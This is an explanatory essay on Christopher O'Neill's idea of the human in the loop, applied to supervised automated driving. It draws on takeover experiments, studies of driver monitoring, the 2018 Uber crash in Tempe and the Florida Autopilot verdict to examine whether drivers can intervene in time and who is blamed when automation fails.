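# Christopher O'Neill on the human "in the loop" of automated driving

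## Who is Christopher O'Neill, and what does he argue about automated driving?

A human in the loop is a person whose monitoring, approval or intervention an automated system is designed to depend on. Christopher O'Neill, who lectures in media at Monash University in Australia, argues that this person's role is ambiguous, and that the ambiguity matters because it leaves people room to question automation and intervene in it. He pays particular attention to what happens when people use a technology in ways its designers did not intend.

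O'Neill makes this argument about automated systems in general. A search found no text of his on driving, and the evidence on cars here comes from other researchers. Cars are still a good test of the argument, because a car that steers itself while its driver watches the road depends on a human in the loop at every moment, and people can die when the driver fails to step in.

O'Neill came to automation through research on bodies and workplaces, not transport. He wrote his doctorate at the University of Melbourne on sensors that measure the body, then spent three years at Monash as a postdoctoral fellow of the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), a research centre with members at several Australian universities. There he developed a critical analysis of the human's role in automated work and surveillance, as Campbell (2025) reports in *ADM+S Affiliate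 Dr Christopher O’Neill awarded prestigious Fulbright Scholarship*. He then held a research fellowship at Deakin University. According to ADM+S's profile *Christopher O'Neill*, a Fulbright award for 2025–2026 then took him to the Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism at the University of Southern California, where he studied how automation, technological error and human oversight are related. His host was the communication scholar Mike Ananny, and according to Campbell, the plan was to use the errors of automated systems to uncover assumptions that normally stay hidden in them.

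### The loop, the levels and the takeover

The loop in "human in the loop" is a feedback loop, an idea from control engineering. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Similarly, the driver of an ordinary car sees it drift towards the edge of the lane, turns the wheel, and checks whether she has corrected enough. When a car steers itself, its sensors and software run that loop while the driver watches. Engineers still count her as in the loop because the design relies on her to step in, although some writers say she is "on" it. The phrase therefore covers two different jobs, steering and watching a machine steer.

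SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take control (Suryana, Nordhoff and Calvert, 2025). At Level 3, conditional automation, the car drives and watches the road under set conditions, and the driver must take over when asked. From Level 4 up, the car must bring itself to safety without a person's help.

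In a takeover, the driver goes from supervising the automation to driving the car. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues give two reasons why Level 3 cars need takeovers: the technology still has limits, for example in difficult driving conditions, and the law restricts what a car may do alone. When a Level 3 car reaches one of these limits, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control. She may have been reading a message, so she has to look up, work out what the traffic is doing, take the wheel and decide what to do. A Level 2 driver has less to catch up on because she is already supposed to be watching for trouble, but she may get no signal, and the takeover then begins only when she notices that something is wrong.

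A supervisor who has lost track of the situation or lost physical control is out of the loop. In Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, researchers report a gap between how drivers thought they were performing and how they actually drove, which suggests that the drivers misunderstood what the automation does. One of the researchers cites a fatal 2016 crash in the United States as a worst case. The Tesla's Autopilot, which controls steering and speed, had been active for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

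Drivers in Australia, where O'Neill works, already use what its makers call supervised self-driving, but the country has yet to settle the rules for it, according to the University of Melbourne's *‘Supervised’ self-driving cars are here*.

### The driver as a brake

In *Inventing the Human-in-the-Loop*, a talk at the University of Melbourne, O'Neill (2023) traces the human in the loop to the "man-in-the-middle" in the diagrams of cybernetics, the science of control and communication that took shape in the 1940s. Researchers in ergonomics and human factors, who study how people work with machines, then built theories around this figure. More recently, he says, European law has adopted it as a "brake" on runaway automation, especially where states use automated systems to provide welfare services. For example, an official might review a decision about someone's benefits before it takes effect.

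Readers can check these claims about the past against engineering texts and court rulings. The claims also help explain why O'Neill calls the figure of the human in the loop controversial. An engineer who includes a person in a control diagram wants to know how that component will behave, while a lawyer who insists on a person wants to protect someone from the machine. The supervising driver has to be both a working part of the car and the safeguard against its failures.

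The rest of the argument is interpretation. O'Neill borrows the term catachresis from French-language research on work. In linguistics, the word means the misuse of language, above all the use of a word outside its established category. The "leg" of a table is a textbook case, since speakers needed a name for the thing and took one from the body. Researchers on work extended the term to tools, so knocking in a nail with a wrench is also a catachresis. O'Neill writes that this kind of misuse can get workers past an unforeseen obstacle or reveal their ingenuity in reimagining how the work is done.

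He adds that work researchers developed the idea at the same time as post-structuralist philosophers were describing language itself as catachrestic. Those philosophers held that no word has a fixed meaning and that speakers are always shifting words out of place, so misuse is a normal condition of language. O'Neill wants to look at the human in the loop in that light. He thinks the question has become newly relevant as large language models enter government and production. He concludes that the figure could offer a way of thinking about how people might interpret automation, and intervene in it, as a part of social life.

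This goes further than the legal idea of a brake. A brake can only slow or stop the machine, but the person O'Neill describes can also reconsider what the machine is for. This is also the easiest part of his argument to dispute. Whether an unintended use counts as ingenuity or negligence often depends on how it turns out and who is judging, and O'Neill's abstract includes no test for telling them apart. It also includes no claim about how well people perform as supervisors or who should answer for an accident.

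The difficulty shows up in driving, although O'Neill does not make this application himself. A car hands control back in situations its designers' rules don't cover, so the driver has to improvise, as a resourceful worker does when the official procedure fails. But the driver in the 2016 crash also used a technology outside its intended limits, by keeping hands off the wheel for nearly all of 37 minutes, and there is little to admire in that misuse.

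Two further differences make it harder to apply the workplace argument to driving. Workers who adapt a tool to a new purpose usually know it well, while the Macquarie University researchers think it unrealistic to expect car buyers to train for new features. The deliberation O'Neill hopes for also takes time, and a driver may have only seconds, whereas an official can spend an afternoon on a doubtful welfare decision. Such deliberation might fit better earlier, when engineers and regulators decide what to ask of drivers.

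### Errors in measuring the body

In many cars, the driver supervises the automation while a driver monitoring system checks whether the driver is paying attention. The system infers this from sensors, usually a camera or a steering-wheel sensor. O'Neill's older research is relevant to this monitoring of drivers.

His doctoral thesis, *Somaletheia* (2019), is a history of biosensors, which are sensors that produce data about the body and its functions. He follows the researcher Dawn Nafus in using the word broadly, to include heart-rate monitors, devices that record workers' gestures and even home security sensors. A camera that tracks a driver's eyes is also a biosensor by that definition.

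O'Neill argues that the "sensor society", a term he takes from the media scholars Mark Andrejevic and Mark Burdon, has had two births. The more recent came in the early 21st century with small networked sensors. The earlier came in the mid-19th century, when Augustus Pope built an electromagnetic burglar alarm (1852) and the French physiologist Étienne-Jules Marey built a wearable sphygmograph (1859), an instrument that records the pulse. Sensors were later used in factories and workshops. The thesis's illustrations include breathing records that Jules Amar published in 1917, from his studies of workers filing metal. The trace of "a good filer" is even, while that of a 15-year-old apprentice is erratic. Amar judged how well a man worked from a signal his body gave off, and a car that judges alertness from eye movements relies on the same type of inference.

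The thesis's central claim is that biosensors present the body as both a source of truth and an obstacle to it. A pulse carries information about health, but living bodies vary and don't hold still while being measured. O'Neill calls this interplay of revealing and hiding "somaletheia", from the Greek words for body and unconcealment. In his view, the resulting errors drive measurement forward, because those who measure treat the difficulty as something to work through with new techniques and devices.

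He reaches this position through a dispute over whether instruments can capture a living body. The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem held that health cannot be measured or represented. The media theorist Eugene Thacker argued that digital technology and biology now inform each other so thoroughly that the body and its measurement are no longer distinct. Mark Hansen replied to Thacker that a small gap in time always remains between the two. O'Neill studies how institutions manage the body's irregularity and put it to use. He does not treat the living body as a natural source of resistance to technology, or technology as a force that simply turns bodies into resources.

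A car cannot observe a driver's attention directly, so it has to infer it from signs. A camera may misjudge a driver who stares at the road while thinking about dinner, or one who looks away to check a mirror. If O'Neill's historical thesis also holds for driver monitoring, manufacturers will probably respond to such errors by adding sensors and watching the driver more closely, and will be slower to ask whether the driver should have had the job of supervising.

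O'Neill has developed the thesis into a book, *Cultural Techniques of Biosensing: A History of the Body in Error*, which covers the sensors' use in the clinic, the workplace and the home. Its theme, according to ADM+S, is that correcting errors has produced new ways of imagining and surveilling the body. Stanford University Press scheduled it for 2026, and his profile still lists it as forthcoming. A second book, *Facial Recognition in Everyday Life*, written with Andrejevic, Neil Selwyn and other Australian researchers, is due from the same press in early 2027.

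### Automated decisions and fatigue

O'Neill is the first author of *Social Issues in Automated Decision Making*, a 2022 report from a project that covers transport and mobility alongside news and media, health, and social services. According to ADM+S's *Mapping ADM Across Sectors*, the team talked to the leaders of each research area, read academic literature, industry reports and press coverage, and looked for the main uses of automated decisions and their benefits and harms. The team describes the result as a first step, not a definitive account. The project's guiding question goes beyond good design to which economic and political arrangements would allow fair and democratic use of these systems. For a partly automated car, that would mean asking who gains when a company sells a car that drives itself but leaves the customer to supervise it.

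O'Neill's current work on fatigue relates more closely to driving. He is a chief investigator on a project that runs from 2026 to 2029. According to the University of Queensland's *A Cultural History of Workplace Fatigue*, the project's premise is that how people have understood fatigue, over time and in different settings, shapes the technologies that now manage it. The researchers plan to combine historical work with focus groups and consultation, and to study how automated fatigue management affects different kinds of users. One aim is to help designers avoid automated discrimination. For example, if a camera in a vehicle reads some people's faces less accurately than others', it will give some alert drivers needless warnings and fail to warn some drowsy ones.

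The project description concerns workplaces and does not mention private cars, but its question about what counts as fatigue applies to them too. A Level 3 driver can develop what researchers call passive fatigue, which *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes as a state of underload, monotony and falling vigilance that weakens the driver's readiness to take over. This fatigue comes from having too little to do, rather than from the long hours or hard effort most people associate with tiredness at work, and the automation meant to relieve the driver contributes to it.

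## Can a supervising driver take over in time?

In experiments, most supervising drivers take over in time, but a sizeable minority do not, and some of them crash into an obstacle they have been looking at. Reasoning that predates these cars predicts such failures. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), who wrote about operators of automated industrial processes, observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. The irony of automation is that it leaves people with the parts of a job they are least able to do well. In Bainbridge's account, the operator has to watch whether the machine is working correctly and, if it isn't, call someone more experienced or take over, whereas a driver has nobody to call.

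Bainbridge also gave reasons to expect trouble at the takeover itself. Inner Airmanship's *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes her as writing that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator may be a novice again after a long spell of monitoring. Takeovers also tend to come when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs the most skill.

For cars, the evidence on lost skill is thin. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) point out in *Shared control versus traded control in driving* that a proper test would have to keep one group off the automation for a long time while another continued to use it, and few researchers have managed that. Lapses of attention are easier to study, and they are not inevitable. De Winter and colleagues cite experiments in which automation improved drivers' awareness of the traffic. This can happen when drivers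 have a reason to stay attentive, probably because they no longer have to put effort into steering.

### From noticing to acting

A takeover has five steps. The driver notices that she needs to take over, looks at the road, understands what the traffic is doing, decides how to respond, and acts.

She may fail to notice because she misses a faint warning or because no warning comes. If she is looking at a phone, she needs time to look up, and a single glance at the road does not restore normal watchfulness. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite on-road research in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as they do in manual driving. She may misunderstand the situation if she sees the brake lights in front but not the van beside her, or if she believes the automation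 is on when it is off, which researchers call a mode error. She may decide to wait for the car to deal with the problem, or she may act too late or turn the wheel too hard.

At Level 3, the takeover request removes most of the driver's difficulty in noticing that she needs to intervene. At Level 2, the automation can fail without warning, often because its sensors have not registered an obstacle. The driver then has to notice for herself that the car isn't braking. She can't tell from her seat whether it will brake late or not at all, and waiting to find out uses up the distance in which she could act.

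### What five seconds means on the road

iMOVE Australia's *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving safety study*, a Queensland project known as CHAD, advises allowing at least five to six seconds for a safe takeover. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 metres a second, so it travels about 140 to 170 metres in that time. If the driver then has to stop, braking hard at 8 metres per second squared adds about 48 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration).

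The CHAD researchers put 73 members of the public in the driver's seat of a prototype automated car for 30 minutes on test tracks. The five to six seconds they advise would be enough for most drivers, even at their slowest, but only if the rules forbid drivers to do anything else and the warnings consist of sounds and images, without vibration in the seat or belt. The researchers encouraged participants to read or use their phones, but most did not. Early results from follow-up tests suggest that drivers given mental tasks took about two seconds longer on average to take over, during which a car at 100 km/h travels another 56 metres. The advice therefore poorly fits the likely users of Level 3 cars, since the attraction of these cars is that the driver may do something else.

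The CHAD drivers also steered less steadily in the first five seconds after taking over. On average the car stayed within 1.75 metres of its planned path, which the researchers note is within the width of a 3.5-metre urban lane. But a car 1.75 metres off the centre of such a lane has half its body in the next one.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology gave drivers slightly more time in a simulator experiment reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025). The drivers worked on a memory task while the car drove, and the takeover request came when the car was seven seconds from a collision scene ahead. At 100 km/h, a car travels 194 metres in seven seconds. A driver who needs six seconds to take over has 28 metres left, which is too short a distance to stop in, so she would have to steer around the obstacle. A draft Australian rule from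 2021 gives the driver ten seconds to respond, or about 280 metres at that speed, before the car must bring itself to safety.

### Slower to steer, then too sharp

Louw, Merat and Jamson (2015), in *Engaging with highly automated driving*, tested what drivers lose when they stop steering and when they also stop watching the road. Sixteen people aged 19 to 26 drove a desktop simulator at the University of Leeds. For one minute at a time, they drove manually, watched the road while the car drove itself, or read aloud from a tablet while the car drove itself. Then the vehicle in front changed lane, revealing a stationary vehicle 6.5 seconds away. In the automated runs, a beep signalled that the automation had switched off.

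Nobody crashed, but after automation the drivers took longer to start steering than in manual driving, and then swerved harder. This was true even of those who had watched the road throughout, and the researchers found no significant difference in these measures between them and the drivers who had been reading. Louw and colleagues concluded that being out of the loop is largely a matter of physical control, and that attention has a subtler effect. Bainbridge's point about disuse can't explain the result, because one minute is too short for driving skills to fade.

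The experiment probably understates the problem. The participants were young, the periods of automation were brief, and each person went through 13 trials, so they learned what to expect. A driver on a real road may go months before her first such emergency.

### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Researchers at Volvo Cars tested something closer to that situation with 106 drivers on a Swedish test track. The drivers, all Volvo employees whose jobs did not involve automated driving, supervised a car that followed another at up to 70 km/h. After the supervised car had driven nearly faultlessly for 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag. Across three experiments, the researchers varied how much they told the drivers beforehand and how the car reminded them to supervise.

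| Preparation and reminders | Drivers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Short instructions, no reminders | 30 | 6 steered away; the car braked by itself for everyone |
| Two-page manual, reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 crashed |
| Half-hour training, reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 crashed |
| Half-hour training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 crashed |

Without reminders, 11 of the 30 drivers looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders largely prevented these lapses but not the crashes. When the car no longer braked by itself, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle. The researchers report that these drivers had their eyes on it. According to the measurements, though, in the last five seconds about six of them glanced away at some point and about 15 kept their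 eyes on the road throughout.

The trained drivers had learned in the classroom that the car might not detect objects on the road. Most of those who crashed said afterwards that they had realised too late that they needed to act. On a seven-point scale, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, against 3.8 for those who did not. They seem to have trusted half an hour of smooth driving more than their training. They therefore failed at deciding, the fourth step of the takeover, because they expected the car to brake and waited for it, as drivers are prone to do when a Level 2 system fails without warning.

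The 28% crash rate does not apply directly to real roads, because experimenters sat in the car, there was no other traffic, and some of the drivers who crashed said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. But the result still counts against the assumption that an attentive driver will intervene.

### Level 3 drivers who kept watching

Most takeover research takes place in simulators. Bazilinskyy and colleagues instead took eight professional driving assessors, who train driving examiners, into real Dutch traffic jams. Each assessor sat in the back of a converted Renault behind a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road, while a hidden professional drove the car as a Level 3 system would. The assessors could take their eyes off the road until they received a request to take over, and they said aloud what they were thinking.

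They mostly kept watching anyway. They looked for the cause of each request and often anticipated trouble before the system reported any, so they treated a Level 3 car much like a Level 2 one. This is encouraging, but they were experts whose job is to judge driving, on a short first ride, and having to talk about the traffic probably helped them concentrate on it. They also took over by pressing two buttons, so the experiment could not measure how well they would have steered afterwards.

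The study provides little evidence about bored commuters in their second year with such a car. Researchers may have few chances to observe such drivers soon, because some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, high costs and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

### The evidence that drivers stay alert

The best evidence that drivers can take over in time comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, researchers recorded Tesla drivers on ordinary trips and examined 18,928 moments when Autopilot was switched off. They identified 8,729 of these as "tricky situations" and judged that the driver had responded in time in every one. According to a summary by the Slashdot reader Rei, in *MIT Study*, drivers anticipated the problem in about 90% of these situations, before they needed to react. The sample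 of events is far larger than any test track could supply.

Still, the true rate of missed situations could be above zero even though the researchers counted none. By a standard statistical rule, if something fails to happen in *n* independent trials, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, which here is one missed situation in 2,900. Rei's figures imply about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, so a miss every 37,500 miles would be compatible with the data, and a large fleet covers that distance many times a day. The selection of cases is also a problem, because the researchers looked for tricky situations among the moments when Autopilot was switched off. A driver who never noticed a danger, and was lucky, would have left it on.

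The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* criticises how the MIT study chose its drivers. The researchers checked the criminal and driving records of those who borrowed MIT's cars and gave them more training than an ordinary buyer gets. They recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where enthusiasts and shareholders might want to show the system at its best. The article's writer discloses that the lead researcher had blocked him on Twitter, but his points about recruitment don't depend on that quarrel. The MIT team warned that its drivers were unusually interested in technology, that attention might slip over a longer period, and that Autopilot's frequent imperfections may have kept people alert. The last warning is the irony of automation in reverse, and suggests the result might not hold for a better system.

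A later study using data from the same MIT programme found that drivers paid noticeably less attention with Autopilot on, Electrek reported. The study examined 290 occasions on which drivers took back control, according to Input's *Tesla's Autopilot makes drivers less attentive to the road*. Both findings can be true, because a driver may look at the road less and still respond in time to problems she sees coming. That leaves open whether she would respond in time to sudden ones.

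### What a driver monitoring system can detect

Car makers' main remedy is the driver monitoring system. Steering-wheel sensors register touch or small turning forces, while cameras track the eyes or head. If the driver seems inattentive, the system reminds her to pay attention, usually with an image or text at first, then with sounds or vibration. If she still does not respond, some cars slow down and lock her out of the automation, often for the rest of the trip.

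In *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT studied how people adapt to this. They followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 reminders, nearly all of which ended at the first, silent stage.

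The drivers learned how long they could do something else before the car warned them. Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose by 26% per mile driven on Autopilot, while reminders that escalated further fell by 64%. Drivers took their hands off the wheel and looked away from the road more around the time of a reminder, and they let go again sooner once it ended. Mueller and colleagues also see some good in this, because it shows that safeguards can shape behaviour, and they suggest that earlier and faster escalation might give drivers less opportunity to do other things. Lockouts became rarer over the month, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the study provides little evidence of how they affect people in general.

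The steering-wheel sensor did not measure attention well. In about half of the first-stage reminders for which the video showed the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel but had not moved it enough to register. Drivers silenced 126 reminders with a knee or another part of the body. The reminders also drew attention away from the road, because the message appeared on a screen in the centre of the car. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it.

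Cameras avoid some of these errors but introduce others. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's hands-free system, which monitors whether drivers watch the road. Funk (2026) reports in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* that the system failed to detect either driver's distraction. One driver appeared to be looking at a phone she held on top of the steering wheel.

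Better cameras may catch cases like hers, but as Mueller and colleagues note, no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking. In the Volvo experiments, seven of the nine drivers who crashed despite reminders to hold the wheel had their hands on it. A monitoring system would have classed them as attentive, but they did not believe it was their job to act.

Another option is haptic shared control, in which the car applies guiding forces to the wheel while the driver keeps steering. She therefore stays in the physical loop that mattered in the Leeds experiment. De Winter and his co-authors disagreed about whether this is better than handing control back and forth. They compromised on the view that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and full handovers in simple ones.

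### Supervised self-driving in 2026

Systems that require constant supervision now do most of the driving for some people. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) concerns a Level 2 system, so the owners remain responsible throughout. NPR's *Seniors embrace Tesla automated driving technology despite questions about safety* (2026) describes an 89-year-old woman near Denver who barely touches the wheel or pedals on the winding road to her house. Such drivers may well be safer with the system, but someone who relies on it because her sight or reactions have weakened still needs them to supervise it.

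Drivers also have to guess what the car can detect. Perry and Ammari (2026), in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, interviewed 16 American owners, most of them Tesla drivers, and found that they had developed their own theories. One had seen his car swerve around a deer but drive straight at large boxes and potholes, and concluded that size mattered. Another thought the car avoided only things that looked like traffic cones. This is close to the interpretive work that O'Neill hopes people will do with automation, and it helped some drivers decide where to switch the system off. But they had no way to check their theories, and a wrong one could leave a driver waiting for the car to brake, as in the Volvo experiments.

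Tesla's driver-assistance systems were involved in a record 236 reported crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla's record month*). The count does not show whether supervision is getting worse, because it does not account for the distance driven. The chair of the National Transportation Safety Board has also warned against using such figures to compare carmakers, because Tesla reports its crashes more thoroughly than others do.

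Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* described "a new report" arguing that these systems can become more dangerous as they improve. The report is a *New York Times* article of 22 September 2026. Carscoops cites experts on "automation complacency" but names no study. The idea goes back to Bainbridge, and the Volvo experiments partly support it by showing that very reliable automation leaves some drivers unready. They do not show that better automation causes more crashes, because no participant drove a less reliable car for comparison.

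Whether improving the automation makes the car more dangerous depends on how often the system fails and how often the driver misses a failure. Suppose a system fails every 100 kilometres and its driver misses one failure in 1,000. That gives one uncaught failure every 100,000 kilometres. If an improved system fails every 1,000 kilometres but its more relaxed driver misses one failure in 100, the risk is unchanged. If the driver misses one in 50, the risk doubles. Improvement makes the car more dangerous only if the share of failures the driver misses rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls, and none of these studies measured both.

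## Who is held responsible when the automation fails?

When a partly automated car crashes, responsibility usually falls on the driver first, and sometimes only on the driver. O'Neill leaves open who is to blame, but carmakers, legislators and police have mostly treated the person supervising the automation as an ordinary driver.

### How responsibility reaches the driver

Carmakers start assigning responsibility before the journey, by writing in their manuals and terms of use that the driver must watch the road and be ready to take control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts that when Tesla released Autosteer in 2015, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and that this was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". Such instructions explain the job to the driver and give the company something to cite after a crash. The crashes of trained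 drivers in the Volvo experiments suggest that they do less to change how people drive.

Traffic law also imposes a duty on drivers, regardless of what they have agreed to. Arizona, for example, requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and forbids them to watch television images while driving. A prosecutor there said that safety must be a driver's first priority whatever technology the car has, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

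After a crash, police tend to begin with the last person who could have prevented it. A camera may have recorded that person's face in the final seconds, while the engineers' decisions have to be traced through software and company records that take months to examine. The day after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, police chief Sylvia Moir told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault. She did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators took 20 months to publish their full account.

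### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone folds in a collision to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. Here the roles are reversed, because blaming the human operator protects the reputation of the technology.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then mishandled a recoverable stall. French investigators described problems with the sensors, the aircraft's feedback to the crew and the crew's training, as well as the crew's mistakes, but American news reports focused on the pilots.

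Elish traces this partly to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the aircraft still crashes, the pilot is the only remaining component that could have failed. The same reasoning could apply to a Level 3 car that issues its takeover request on time, even if many drivers would need longer.

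Negligence ordinarily concerns whether a person took reasonable care. Elish also asks how that person came to be in a position where the system's failure would look like their own carelessness. She distinguishes being put in that position from scapegoating, because it can happen without anyone planning it.

Elish also describes a case in which the pattern did not appear. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered no dose. Investigators had already spent months on the causes when the accidents became widely known, and the blame went to the software and the manufacturer. Elish studies public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves aside theories of legal liability. Her concept is therefore not enough to show that people have blamed the wrong person, which also requires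 an account of who deserved the blame.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber intended the car, a converted Volvo, to eventually drive itself on mapped routes, but during testing Vasquez had to watch the road at all times, so she had the duties of a Level 2 driver.

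The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators reconstructed the last six seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera facing Vasquez.

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
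|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Travels at about 71 km/h | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead; the software classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | The software classes her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | It classes her as "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
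| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and withholds braking for one second | Looks up at about 1.0 |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | The automation disengages at 63 km/h | Turns the wheel |

The car detected Herzberg in good time but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to expect such pedestrians, and the drivers said they encountered them regularly.

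Uber's engineers deliberately included the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, but it did not signal to her that the second had begun. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit, it would not brake hard just to reduce the force of the impact.

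Uber had also arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever the self-driving system was on, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With its braking active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, and she looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed no interaction.

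The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. That is plausible but not certain, because some drivers in the Volvo experiments hit an obstacle they had seen.

The Board named as the probable cause Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. It listed these contributing factors:

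- Uber assessed safety risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers ineffectively and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. The Board attributed all of this to a poor safety culture.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
- Arizona's Department of Transportation did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

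Uber had reason to expect that safety drivers would use their phones at the wheel. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them. But supervisors rarely watched the recordings from inside the cars, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award. About five months before the crash, Uber also stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars.

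The NTSB's finding of "probable cause" does not assign fault, and federal law keeps the agency's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Jones Day (2019) explains that Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest, because it had worked with Uber on a safety campaign. Yavapai's chief prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. Fortune (2019) reported that she gave no reasons but recommended that police investigate Vasquez further.

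Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). She also had to pay restitution. Uber paid a settlement to Herzberg's family soon after the crash, but no court ruled on the company's conduct.

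Vasquez fits Elish's concept only in part. She had more control than the Air France pilots, because looking at the road would probably have been enough to prevent the crash. But Uber's engineers had designed a car that left her to handle an emergency without alerting her to it, and its managers had removed the colleague who might have noticed. The criminal case did not examine those decisions.

### The Florida verdict against Tesla

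A crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 ended differently for the manufacturer. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 100 km/h and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share is roughly $43 million. It also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to $243 million, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

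According to Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*, Tesla's lawyers said that McGee had accepted responsibility from the first day. The company also argued that his foot was on the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer replied that the name Autopilot misled people about a system that only assists the driver. In its pretrial ruling, the court mentioned a 2016 Tesla video that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The footage was staged, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Advertising supervision as a formality weakens a company's case for blaming drivers who don't supervise the car.

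The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, lists the case as pending. The Chamber wants the court to reject any duty on carmakers to adopt safety features that are not industry standard. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the net compensatory damages. If "net" means Tesla's own share, that limit would be about $128 million.

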